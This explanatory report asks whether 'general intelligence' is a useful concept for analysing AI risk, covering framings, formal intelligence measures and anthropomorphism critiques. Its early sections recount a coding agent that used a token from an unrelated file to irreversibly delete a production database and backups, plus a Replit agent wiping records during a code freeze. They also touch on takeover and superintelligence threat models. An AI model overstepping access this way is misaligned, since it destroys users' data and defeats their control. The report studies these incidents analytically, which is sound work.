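# Is general intelligence a suitable concept for analysing AI risk?

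## The question and the terms it needs

General intelligence is the supposed capacity to perform well across many kinds of task, including new ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with this capacity at or above the human level, though definitions differ. Analysts of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often start by imagining such a machine and asking what it would do.

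Critics think this is a bad place to begin because, in their view, it assumes without argument that the machine will act like a human agent and that its power will grow with its intelligence. Some compare this to how people have seen intent in storms and earthquakes. Defenders reply that they can state the danger without supposing a human-like mind, and that advanced AI differs from other hazards in important ways. The dispute matters in practice because how people first describe a danger affects what they look for and what they build to prevent it.

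### Threat models and framings

A threat model is an account of what could cause harm, by which steps, and what would stop it. Threat modeling comes from computer security. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* reduces it to four questions: what the system is, what can go wrong with it, what to do about that, and whether the work was good enough. Someone applying them to an online bank might describe the login page, notice that a thief could try millions of passwords, limit the number of attempts, and check that the limit works.

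All of this depends on how the analyst first describes the system. That description is a framing, meaning a starting description of a problem that fills gaps in knowledge with default assumptions. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, developed a version of this idea in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974). He proposed that people understand situations through stock descriptions, or frames, whose slots already hold "default" values, so a frame can contain many details the situation does not warrant. For example, someone who hears about a child's birthday party pictures a cake before anyone has mentioned one. There usually is a cake, but default assumptions become a problem when people cannot distinguish them from evidence.

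Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, points out that the phrase "threat model" implies a threat actor, someone who means harm, whereas some AI risks involve no such person. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that defines threat modelling as identifying how "different threat actors could leverage frontier AI" to bring about a catastrophe. Taken literally, that definition leaves out unintended harms. This report uses the term in a wider sense that covers both intended and unintended harms.

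### One deletion, three framings

A real case shows how much difference a framing can make. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The database held live customer data. A coding agent is a program that lets a language model edit files, run commands and call outside services. This one was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

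Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes what happened, largely from the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The agent was working in a test copy of the software when it hit a problem with a credential. It found a token, a short string of code that works as a digital key, in an unrelated file and used it to send a delete command to Railway, the company's cloud host. The storage volume it deleted also held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and wiped the backups too. Railway later restored the data, but the OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), puts the outage at 30 hours. Fortune (2025) reported an earlier case in which an agent made by Replit wiped records on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze meant to prevent any changes.

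An analyst who treats the PocketOS deletion as a software fault would ask about access and safeguards, and Railway's own account answers several of those questions. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* explains that the token gave access to everything in the account, far more than the work required. A deletion made through Railway's dashboard could be cancelled within 48 hours, but the same deletion made through the programming interface took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface. Abdelwahab writes for an interested party, but these facts can be checked, and the remedies are simple and work regardless of who or what sends the command. This analysis doesn't explain why the command was sent. Abdelwahab notes that Railway's interface treated the agent exactly as it would have treated an automated deployment script.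 But a deployment script would not have used a key from an unrelated file to get past an error, as the agent did.

An analyst who suspects misuse instead looks for a person who wanted the records deleted, and asks how that person got access and whether the model should have refused. Chin's list of safeguards against misuse includes checking customers' identity, detecting malicious use and strengthening security around the model. In the PocketOS case the analyst finds no such person, so they must either close the investigation or stretch "misuse" to cover a careless grant of access. The questions are still worth asking, because if a resentful employee had told the agent to delete the database, Railway would have received the same valid command, and a review of token permissions would not have identified the employee.

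The remaining option is to treat the deletion as the act of an agent with its own goal. The analyst then asks what the system was pursuing, whether it would have tried another route if the token had failed, and whether it would behave the same way under observation. These questions also apply to systems with more access and better abilities, which Railway's repairs do not cover. They are much harder to answer because they require experiments under altered conditions, and the log records only a single deletion.

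This framing also hides the role of the people who left the token in a file, chose instant deletion and sold the product. In *'Going rogue'* (Ahmed, 2026), a column on the language of AI incidents, the neuroscientist Anil Seth warns that such wording makes the problem of control harder, and the AI researcher Kate Crawford describes "accountability laundering", in which designer, deployer and user each blame someone else.

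When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it produced something close to a confession, including the line Live Science used for its headline. This reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a language model generates text from patterns in its training data and the conversation so far. An apology is a likely continuation when a user has just described a disaster and demanded reasons. An analyst who has already adopted the agent framing will be tempted to read the reply as testimony.

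People switch between framings without noticing. The OECD entry, whose text is labelled AI-generated, attributes the deletion both to a misinterpreted task and to an "autonomous decision". Abdelwahab writes that the agent "decided" deletion was a reasonable step, then immediately calls it a next-word predictor. In AI Incident Database headlines, the agent "goes rogue".

Some experimental evidence suggests that such choices affect judgement, but it is uneven. *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015) reports that people who read about crime as a beast lean towards more police, while those who read about it as a virus lean towards social reform. The evidence for AI is weaker. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes a study in which 122 students read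 a story about a medical chatbot whose advice put patients in hospital. The wording presented the AI as either an agent or an instrument. Average ratings barely differed, and the company's average responsibility rating was slightly higher in the agent version, at 72 out of 100 against 69. Only a regression suited to the skewed data showed the predicted effect, with readers of the agent version holding the company less responsible. This result should be given little weight, because it comes from one small student sample and depends on the choice of statistics.

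### Agency, anthropomorphism and misalignment

Agency means selecting actions for their expected effect on a goal, and changing them when obstacles appear. A thermostat doesn't meet the second condition, because it keeps sending the same signal if the boiler breaks. The PocketOS agent seems to have a modest degree of agency, since it took another approach when an error blocked its work. Human-like agency is agency together with human features such as a sense of self, lasting desires, fear of death or ambition. The agent showed no sign of these features in the nine seconds.

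Anthropomorphism is attributing human mental traits to something without adequate grounds. Saying that an AI agent changed course because its first attempt failed may accurately describe what the program did, but saying that it panicked or felt remorse goes well beyond the evidence. So a critic who calls a description anthropomorphic has to show that it lacks adequate grounds.

Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. It is hard to tell from an ordinary mistake. The agent may have pursued what its users wanted but been wrong about what the storage volume contained, or it may have pursued the removal of an error message and given little weight to anything else its users cared about. The deletion fits both explanations, but the first calls for better information about the system and the second for different training.

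It also matters whether a machine chooses its goals or only the means to them, and ordinary people seem to handle that distinction badly. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) showed British and American participants versions of a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts, and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how far the AI and its user had each caused the loss. About fifty people read each version.

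| Version of the story | AI as cause | User as cause |
|---|---|---|
| User sets the goal and the means | 62 | 82 |
| User sets the goal, AI picks the means | 80 | 51 |
| AI sets the goal and the means | 78 | 48 |

Ratings shifted towards the AI when it chose the means. They hardly moved further when it also chose the goal, even though in that version the AI sought money to gain influence over society. On the available accounts, PocketOS belongs in the middle row, since the agent chose to delete the data while carrying out a task people had given it. If these results generalise, many readers will judge it much as they would judge a machine that had chosen its own goal. The study measures intuitions about invented stories, so it doesn't show what AI systems are like. It does suggest that analysts should not rely on intuition to distinguish an AI that chooses only the means from one that also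 chooses the goal.

### How general intelligence became the usual starting point

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) traces human-level intelligence as the guiding goal of AI research back to at least 1955, when the Dartmouth conference was being planned. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good added that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His argument already contains both of the assumptions that critics now attack, that intelligence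 can be measured on a single scale and that a machine high on that scale might not be docile.

Most AI research in the 1990s dealt with narrow tasks such as playing chess or recognising speech. Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology, and in the early 2000s Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel took it up for research that still aimed at the field's original goal of general intelligence. Companies then adopted the term in their mission statements. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition includes autonomy, so anyone who reasons from it already assumes something close to agency.

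The philosopher Nick Bostrom presented the best-known version of the risk argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Bostrom argued that such a system could be dangerous with almost any final goal, because the same means, such as gaining resources and continuing to operate, are useful for many goals.

In 2023 the argument reached politics. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in AI training and warned of "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity. Soon afterwards the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading researchers, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, note that Ursula von der Leyen, the President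 of the European Commission, repeated this warning in a speech to the European Parliament that September. The Center's statement mentions neither minds nor general intelligence.

### Three questions that the debate merges

Bareis and colleagues read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that anthropomorphic descriptions prevail and that AGI is still poorly defined. Their review is qualitative, openly critical of the field, and based on a literature search from September 2024, but it helps identify who holds which position. Among the critics it covers, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace talk of AGI and extinction to a group of ideologies that includes transhumanism and longtermism. On the other side, Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by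 2100 at the latest. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy holds that nobody can guarantee lasting control over a superintelligence.

These people are often answering different questions:

1. Does "general intelligence" name one property?
2. Does using it bring in agency and scale without argument?
3. Does the case for AI risk need it?

Settling one of these questions does not settle the others. A critic who shows that AGI has no agreed meaning has not shown that fears of extinction are baseless, and a defender cannot establish that the concept is sound by pointing to a dangerous system. Even if general intelligence turned out to be one property, we would still not know whether a machine that had it would pursue any goal.

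What the term means and whether the danger is real are separate questions, as a reply from the defenders' side shows. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, answer that even if intelligence is only a loose collection of rules of thumb, each good for its own task, a machine that had mastered the whole collection would still be "clearly dangerous". They give no argument for this at that point, but the logic holds, because a danger can rest on a list of abilities. Dung's account, as Bareis and colleagues quote it, uses such a list. It requires superiority in some fields such as planning, persuasion, hacking and science, plus reasonable competence in many others. In the PocketOS case, the agent could find a key and write a valid command, and it had access to a live system. Together these were enough to cause harm, whether or not the abilities share a common source.

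Good's argument depends more on intelligence being a single property. His machine improves its own design, and all its other abilities improve too. If intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, defenders of the argument have to show why getting better at designing AI would also make the machine better at persuasion or strategy. Denying that intelligence is one property therefore weakens some arguments for AI risk considerably and others very little.

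Evidence from public debate supports the same conclusion. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists on that topic disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, agreed about the current state of the technology but disagreed about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. An agreed definition of AGI would not have resolved their disagreement. However, one podcast is a narrow sample, and the method is limited as evidence on the question about unargued assumptions, because speakers across the whole collection left about 40 per cent of their definitional premises unstated and the software had to infer them.

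## What "general intelligence" means and whether it names one thing

Someone who says that a machine has general intelligence may mean at least five different things. People easily confuse these meanings because a typical adult tends to have all the abilities involved, but a machine can have some of them without the others.

### Five senses of the term

The oldest sense of "general intelligence" comes from psychology. In the early twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a quantity called g, for general intelligence, which they estimate from a person's scores on many tests. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe g as the statistical correlation between different mental abilities. It therefore depends on how people differ. If everyone scored the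 same, there would be no differences for g to summarise, even though nobody had become less able. The pattern may also not hold outside our species. Language models can beat the average human on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that high scores on these tests correlate with wider abilities in humans at best.

Breadth of tasks is a simpler idea. A chess program that beats every human cannot drive a car, and a system that could do both would be more general. But to measure breadth, someone has to decide what counts as a separate task. Translating from French and translating from German could count as one task or two.

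A machine might have great breadth only because its makers had loaded it with thousands of skills. Some researchers therefore reserve the term "general intelligence" for the ability to learn new tasks. Psychologists make a similar distinction between crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has acquired, and fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child learns quickly but fails at things any adult can do. They think disagreement over this question is about how much time to allow for solving a problem. Solving a hard problem immediately may require only experience, and solving it eventually may require only trying a vast number of answers, so they take intelligence to be the ability to learn as fast as the problem allows.

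In public debate, "general intelligence" probably most often means human-level performance. Google DeepMind describes AGI as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. This definition doesn't specify which humans or which tasks, and people's choices have varied widely. Chess once seemed a pinnacle of human intellect but lost that status when machines mastered it. In 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* The later "coffee test" asks a machine to make coffee in a stranger's home, which a language model without a body can't do, however much it knows.

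The last definition is economic substitution, as in OpenAI's charter, which describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Whether a machine meets this standard depends partly on the economy, because changes in wages, laws or tastes affect which work is valuable. A machine could therefore come to meet the standard without being altered. A large collection of narrow programs, each doing one job, might also qualify. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus complain in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that economic definitions replace an idea that was originally about cognition.

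A program that could master any new board game within an hour but do nothing else would score highly on learning within its field and poorly on breadth, and it would replace very few workers. Whether it has general intelligence depends on which sense of the term the speaker means.

### A formula for intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected dozens of definitions of intelligence, mostly from psychologists, and tried to capture what they have in common. They settled on "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments," which they then expressed mathematically.

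In their setup, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up 81 per cent of the time and one head only 18 per cent. A player who always guesses one head would do badly in this biased game, while a player who watches the results and adjusts can do well in both.

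The formula adds up an agent's performance over every possible environment of this kind:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, treated as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and produces the next action.
- μ (mu) is one environment, such as the game with fair coins, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate, with total reward kept within a fixed limit.
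- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates the environment. It measures how complex the environment is.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's total score.

An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Performance in the simpler environment therefore counts 1,024 times as much.

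The formula has several advantages. It doesn't refer to humans, so nobody has to choose which humans to use as the standard. It covers learning as well as performance, because the agent doesn't know at the start which environment it faces. It also doesn't depend on how the agent works inside. However, nobody can use it directly as a test. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is only "asymptotically computable", so a calculation can keep getting closer to the true score but can't reach it in a finite time.

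The weights are more of a problem. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. One hundred bits is about the information in twelve characters of ordinary text. Hospitals, power grids and financial markets need much longer descriptions, so the formula gives almost no weight to the environments where a risk analyst would most want to know how a system performs.

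The complexity of an environment also depends on the programming language. A program that generates a chess opponent could be one word long in a language with a built-in command for playing chess, but might run to many pages in another. Mathematicians call this the choice of a reference machine, or universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. For some purposes the choice hardly matters, because switching machines changes K by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. That difference soon has little effect on a system that only predicts a long sequence of data.

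An agent may never recover from a bad choice of reference machine, because a single action can have permanent consequences. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows this using any fixed habit that a program could follow, such as always moving left. The paper describes an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent keeps to the habit, and gives zero reward forever once the agent breaks it. On a suitably chosen reference machine, this environment has a very short program, so it dominates the weighted sum that gives an agent's score. An agent that blindly keeps the habit then scores almost as high as any agent can. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on one machine, can score close to the minimum on another.

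Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective". A defender can answer that these reference machines are contrived, and they admit that one of their constructions is unnatural. But the defender then needs a rule for telling natural machines from contrived ones. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers allowing only machines that can translate to and from a standard machine with a short program, but finds that this just moves the problem to the choice of the standard.

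Once someone has fixed the weights, the formula produces a single number for each agent, but this doesn't show that the number measures a single property. A consumer price index also combines the prices of different things, such as bread and rent, into one number.

### One property or many

Psychologists have long argued about whether g reflects a real capacity in the mind or is only a convenient summary of test scores. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) find the same split among AI researchers, who usually leave their views unstated. Realists hold that one universal process underlies all intelligent behaviour, that science can discover it, and that people can rank systems by how closely they approach it. Pluralists deny all three claims and see intelligence as a collection of different capacities,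 each tied to a particular kind of creature and setting.

One of their examples is the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by keeping track of how far and in which directions it has travelled. In a forest this method would do badly, and an animal that remembered landmarks would do much better. A pluralist concludes that there is no best way to navigate, only ways that suit particular places. A realist replies that the ant and the forest animal are solving the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty, by different methods. The pluralist answers that the "same problem" exists only in the description an outside observer imposes. More facts about ants would not obviously settle this disagreement.

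The split affects how researchers read evidence about AI. When GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, did well in many fields, some researchers at Microsoft saw it as an early form of AGI. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had already warned against treating success at particular tasks as a first step towards general intelligence. She borrowed a comparison from the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who likened this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, Mitchell (2024) adds that researchers dispute whether AGI means anything coherent, although companies and governments are making large decisions based on what they expect it to bring.

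The philosopher Shannon Vallor compares general intelligence with phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed was released when things burned or rusted. Phlogiston did not exist, and the theory of oxygen replaced it. The comparison is useful because "general intelligence" can also seem to explain something while only renaming it. For example, saying that a model does well on many tests because it has a lot of general intelligence adds little. AI could still be dangerous even if general intelligence is not a real property, just as fire was dangerous even though phlogiston did not exist.

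Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, goes further. His first objection in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) is that generality in a machine is an incoherent idea. He is right if he means that no machine could succeed at every task in every setting, but no human could either, and few defenders of the concept claim otherwise. He is also right if he means that generality always depends on which tasks someone has in mind, but we could still call one machine more general than another. Neither claim is strong enough to show that the idea is incoherent. A universal Turing machine is a counterexample, because it can carry out any computation that any other Turing machine can, which makes it general in at least one precise sense. Whether intelligence has anything like this universality is a separate question.

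Chilson and Schwitzgebel make what seems to be the best case against a single scale. They accept a definition close to Legg and Hutter's, in which general intelligence is the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments. To turn this into one number, they argue, someone would have to divide all cognitive work into types of task, decide how much each type matters, and combine the results. For any such model, another with different weights would be about as plausible and would give a very different answer. The problem with reference machines is a mathematical version of this one.

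Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect AI to have "strange intelligence", a pattern of strengths and weaknesses unlike the human one. Image classifiers, programs that label what is in a picture, are an example. Researchers can change a picture too slightly for people to notice, and a classifier that had labelled it correctly will then give it an absurd label. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers were responding consistently to features of the images that people cannot see, which suggests that critics were wrong to take these errors as proof that the programs had learned nothing real. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack intelligence. They conclude that neither one bizarre failure nor an excellent IQ score shows how capable a system is overall.

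Their argument doesn't rule out superintelligence. A machine that outperformed the best humans in every field would score higher whatever weights anyone chose, so no one would need a single scale to call it more capable. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence nearly describes such a machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a machine is unlikely, because AI and the human brain are built so differently that people will probably keep some advantages. This forecast about technology is less secure than their point about weights.

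Pluralism also has a problem, which Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If any strategy that suits its setting counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists would do better to ask about other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to others. This problem is minor for risk analysts, who want to know about danger anyway.

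### The claim that machines already qualify

In a comment published in *Nature* in early February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, they look for ability in many fields (breadth) and strong performance within those fields (depth). They do not require perfection or mastery of everything, because no human has either. They also do not require a human-like way of thinking, since the brain is only one possible design.

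They then consider three increasingly demanding levels of evidence: ordinary literacy and conversation; expert performance, such as gold medals in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people ever achieve. They think that the leading models had reached the first two levels, and that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. Other researchers at the University of California San Diego had reported in March 2025 that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

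Much of the criticism comes from people who use the term differently. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, including the independent pursuit of goals, and that high benchmark scores cannot establish this. Their complaint about the changed meaning will still apply even if their remarks about what models could not yet do in early 2026 soon become outdated, as they may. In *AGI versus broad shallow intelligence*, Marcus quotes Ben Goertzel as saying that he and other early users of the term meant more than a human-like range of knowledge and ability.

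Whether inefficient learning counts against general intelligence also depends on the definition. Chen and colleagues consider the objection that children learn from far fewer examples than language models do. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. In the discussion at Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Elisa Freschi finds this unconvincing, because the enormous gap in data suggests to her that the child recognises a pattern and the model does not. The chess example is a fair reply if general intelligence means what a system can do now, but not if it means how well a system learns, since the player who took ten years was the slower learner.

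Another commenter, Daniel Story, notices a shift in how the comment treats human abilities. The comment starts from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but later calls requiring a body an anthropocentric bias. The definition was already centred on humans, though, and some of what humans do with their minds is control their bodies.

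The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects the method altogether. A table listing a suitable reply to every possible message could in principle pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. He concludes that how a system produces its answers is relevant evidence, and that people reasonably demand less proof from another human because they already know that humans work in similar ways. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, likewise traces the comment's conclusion to functionalism, a theory of mind that emphasises what a system does over what it is made of. This objection has less force for risk than in philosophy of mind, because working instructions for an attack would be just as dangerous from the table as from a thinking being. How a system works still matters for predicting what it will do in untested situations.

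These exchanges leave open whether general intelligence is one property. The comment assumes that humans have it, and sets aside the view that nobody does as too far removed from most discussion of AI. Kenny Easwaran, also at Daily Nous, thinks this assumption is the important step. Someone who doubts that the human abilities form a single property will not change their mind on learning that a machine has many of the same abilities.

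*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment by Chen and colleagues slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", and concludes that the question itself may be the bigger problem. The slip can mislead people. Chen and colleagues say that intelligence does not require autonomy and that a system that only answers questions could qualify, but OpenAI's charter requires autonomy. A reader who accepted the comment's conclusion but used the charter's definition would believe that autonomous systems able to do most valuable work had already arrived, which Chen and colleagues never argued.

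Chen and colleagues have a good reply to people who reject the term merely because it is vague. They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but say that people can recognise clear cases without one. Humans have general intelligence, for example, and a pocket calculator does not. Many useful words work like this. Nobody can say exactly how to weigh a bad knee against poor eyesight when judging health, but anyone can see that a marathon runner is healthier than a patient in intensive care. Such comparisons are safe when almost every reasonable choice of weights gives the same result. Even Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that chess programs are narrower than humans by almost any plausible standard. The term becomes unreliable when two systems have different strengths and the result depends on the weights.

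### Two systems and one total

Suppose that an analyst tests two systems in three fields, each marked out of 100. The systems and scores are invented.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software | 90 | 60 |
| Writing code that exploits them | 90 | 60 |
| Understanding physical scenes | 10 | 60 |
| Plain average | 63.3 | 60 |
| Average with weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 | 42 | 60 |

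If all three fields count equally, A is the more intelligent system. Someone who mainly wants a household robot might well give understanding physical scenes a weight of 0.6 and the other two fields 0.2 each, and B then leads by 18 points. If the remaining weight is always split equally between the two software fields, B overtakes A when the weight on physical scenes passes 0.375, even though neither system has changed.

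Suppose that breaking into a hospital's computers takes a score of at least 80 in both software fields and no understanding of physical scenes. Only A can do it. Yet the two systems' plain averages differ by only 3.3 points, and the weighted average makes A look much weaker. If the analyst investigated any system with a total above 70, neither average would have triggered an investigation.

The plain average ranks the dangerous system, A, first only by luck. If B's developers improved its understanding of physical scenes from 60 to 80, its average would rise to 66.7 and overtake A's, although neither system's ability to attack the hospital would have changed. A third system that scored 63.3 in every field would have the same average as A but could not carry out the attack.

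The analyst could fix this by giving physical scenes a weight of zero. A would then score 90 and B would score 60, which correctly ranks A as more dangerous. But the analyst can only choose those weights after working out how the attack would happen, and the resulting score measures two specific abilities rather than general intelligence. A different attack would need different weights. If a harm required a score of at least 50 in all three fields, B would be the dangerous system and A would fail at the last step. Breadth can therefore matter a great deal for risk, but a total score does not show whether a system has it.

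This also weakens a connection that Oldenburg and colleagues draw between views of intelligence and views of risk. They associate realists with fear of superintelligence, and pluralists with concern about separate dangers in particular settings, often dangers that already exist. Researchers may tend to divide this way, but pluralism doesn't imply that harms will be modest. A pluralist who looked at A's scores could fear a catastrophic cyberattack without believing that A was generally intelligent.

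A total score would be more useful if abilities in AI systems rose and fell together, as human test scores tend to do. A high score in one field would then be some evidence of high scores in others, including untested ones. That would help analysts with harms they have not yet imagined, for which they cannot choose weights in advance. Researchers can measure whether abilities in AI systems do move together, but only if they keep the separate scores.

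## Whether general intelligence implies human-like agency

An analyst with separate scores for a machine's hacking, planning and persuasion knows what it can do, but not whether it will pursue any goal. Many accounts of AI risk nevertheless assume that a generally intelligent machine would resist shutdown and gather resources. Critics suspect that the only basis for this assumption is that people imagine the machine as a human being.

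Venkatesh Rao, a technology writer, and Milton Mueller make this criticism on different grounds. Rao thinks talk of a machine's general intelligence has no clear meaning unless the machine has experiences. Mueller thinks people project their own goals and wish to survive onto machines.

### Rao's argument from experience

Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* (2022), objects to the habit of crediting machines with enlarged versions of traits that people see in themselves. His list includes sentience, consciousness, intentionality, self-awareness and general intelligence. He thinks these words gesture at something real, but too vaguely for anyone to reason with them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

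1. A term such as "general intelligence" means something definite only when it describes a subject that has experience.
2. Current AI systems have no experience.
3. Enlarging a trait that nobody has defined does not define it.
4. Claims about what a "superintelligent" machine would do are therefore ill-posed, and so are the special fears that rest on them.

Rao uses "experience" in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's sense. A being has experience if there is something it is like to be that being, as there presumably is for a bat but not for a stone. Rao doesn't claim that silicon itself rules out experience. He imagines engineers replacing a salamander's neurons one by one with circuits that do the same job, and admits that he can't see why its experience would have to vanish. He also accepts that AI can do harm, though he regards this as ordinary engineering risk.

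Rao is right to criticise people for imagining a superintelligence by scaling up traits they haven't defined. He notes that a Go program may think many more moves ahead than a person, and that people conclude from this that a superintelligence would think further ahead about everything. But listing many steps in advance doesn't by itself show intelligence, since a printed bus timetable lists a thousand.

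In a LessWrong discussion titled *beyond hyperanthropomorphism*, one commenter replies that a timetable can't correct itself when roadworks close a street. This is a good reply because it replaces "intelligence" with a testable ability, revising a plan that has failed. Another commenter asks why a machine that beats everyone at chess couldn't also beat everyone at politics or war. Rao's complaint fully applies here, because chess has fixed rules and a board that both players can see, so success at chess is weak evidence about war.

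Rao denies that current AI has experiences because of what it is trained on. An infant sees near and distant objects, learns where its own body ends, and so comes to separate itself from the world. A language model learns from material that people have put online, which Rao calls a junk heap that isn't about anything. That seems too strong, since a weather report on the internet is still about the weather. His examples are also GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, which produced text and pictures on request, whereas a coding agent in 2026 issues a command, reads the resulting error and tries something else. This doesn't show that such agents have experiences, but Rao needs a better argument than his appeal to training data.

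The claim that intelligence needs a subject with experience matters more, and planning is the best test of it. A program plans if it considers possible actions, predicts where each would lead, ranks the results and picks the action with the best result, none of which mentions experience. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, planned this way. It searched an enormous number of possible continuations and scored the resulting positions with a fairly simple rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, discuss Deep Blue in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*. They are confident that it had no passion for chess and no desire to prove itself, because its programmers understood all of the code. Yet Kasparov had described one of its pawn sacrifices in their 1996 match as "a wonderful and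 extremely human move".

Rao could reply that such programs have some faint experience, and he does allow that there may be something it is like to be AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. But this wouldn't rescue his argument, because some existing AI would then already have what he says it lacks. And if these programs plan without experience, then planning doesn't require it.

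A better reply is that chess is a closed world, in which the program never has to work out what is part of the game and what isn't. Rao thinks that a machine without a coherent experience of the world couldn't act effectively outside such games. This claim is about performance, so people can test it by watching what machines do. The PocketOS agent coped with a messy environment well enough to find a key and use it. Whether or not machines experience anything, their plans matter if they often succeed in such environments, and their failure should reassure us if they don't.

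At the end of his essay, Rao allows that an AI with a robot body, or with training that resembles life in the physical world, might develop enlarged traits that do make sense, and might then pose a problem beyond ordinary engineering. He rates this about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replies on LessWrong that if a powerful agent needs a robot body, people will eventually give it one. He asks whether Rao thinks that nobody will ever build such an AI, that it won't want to crush humanity, or that it won't be able to, and he disputes all three.

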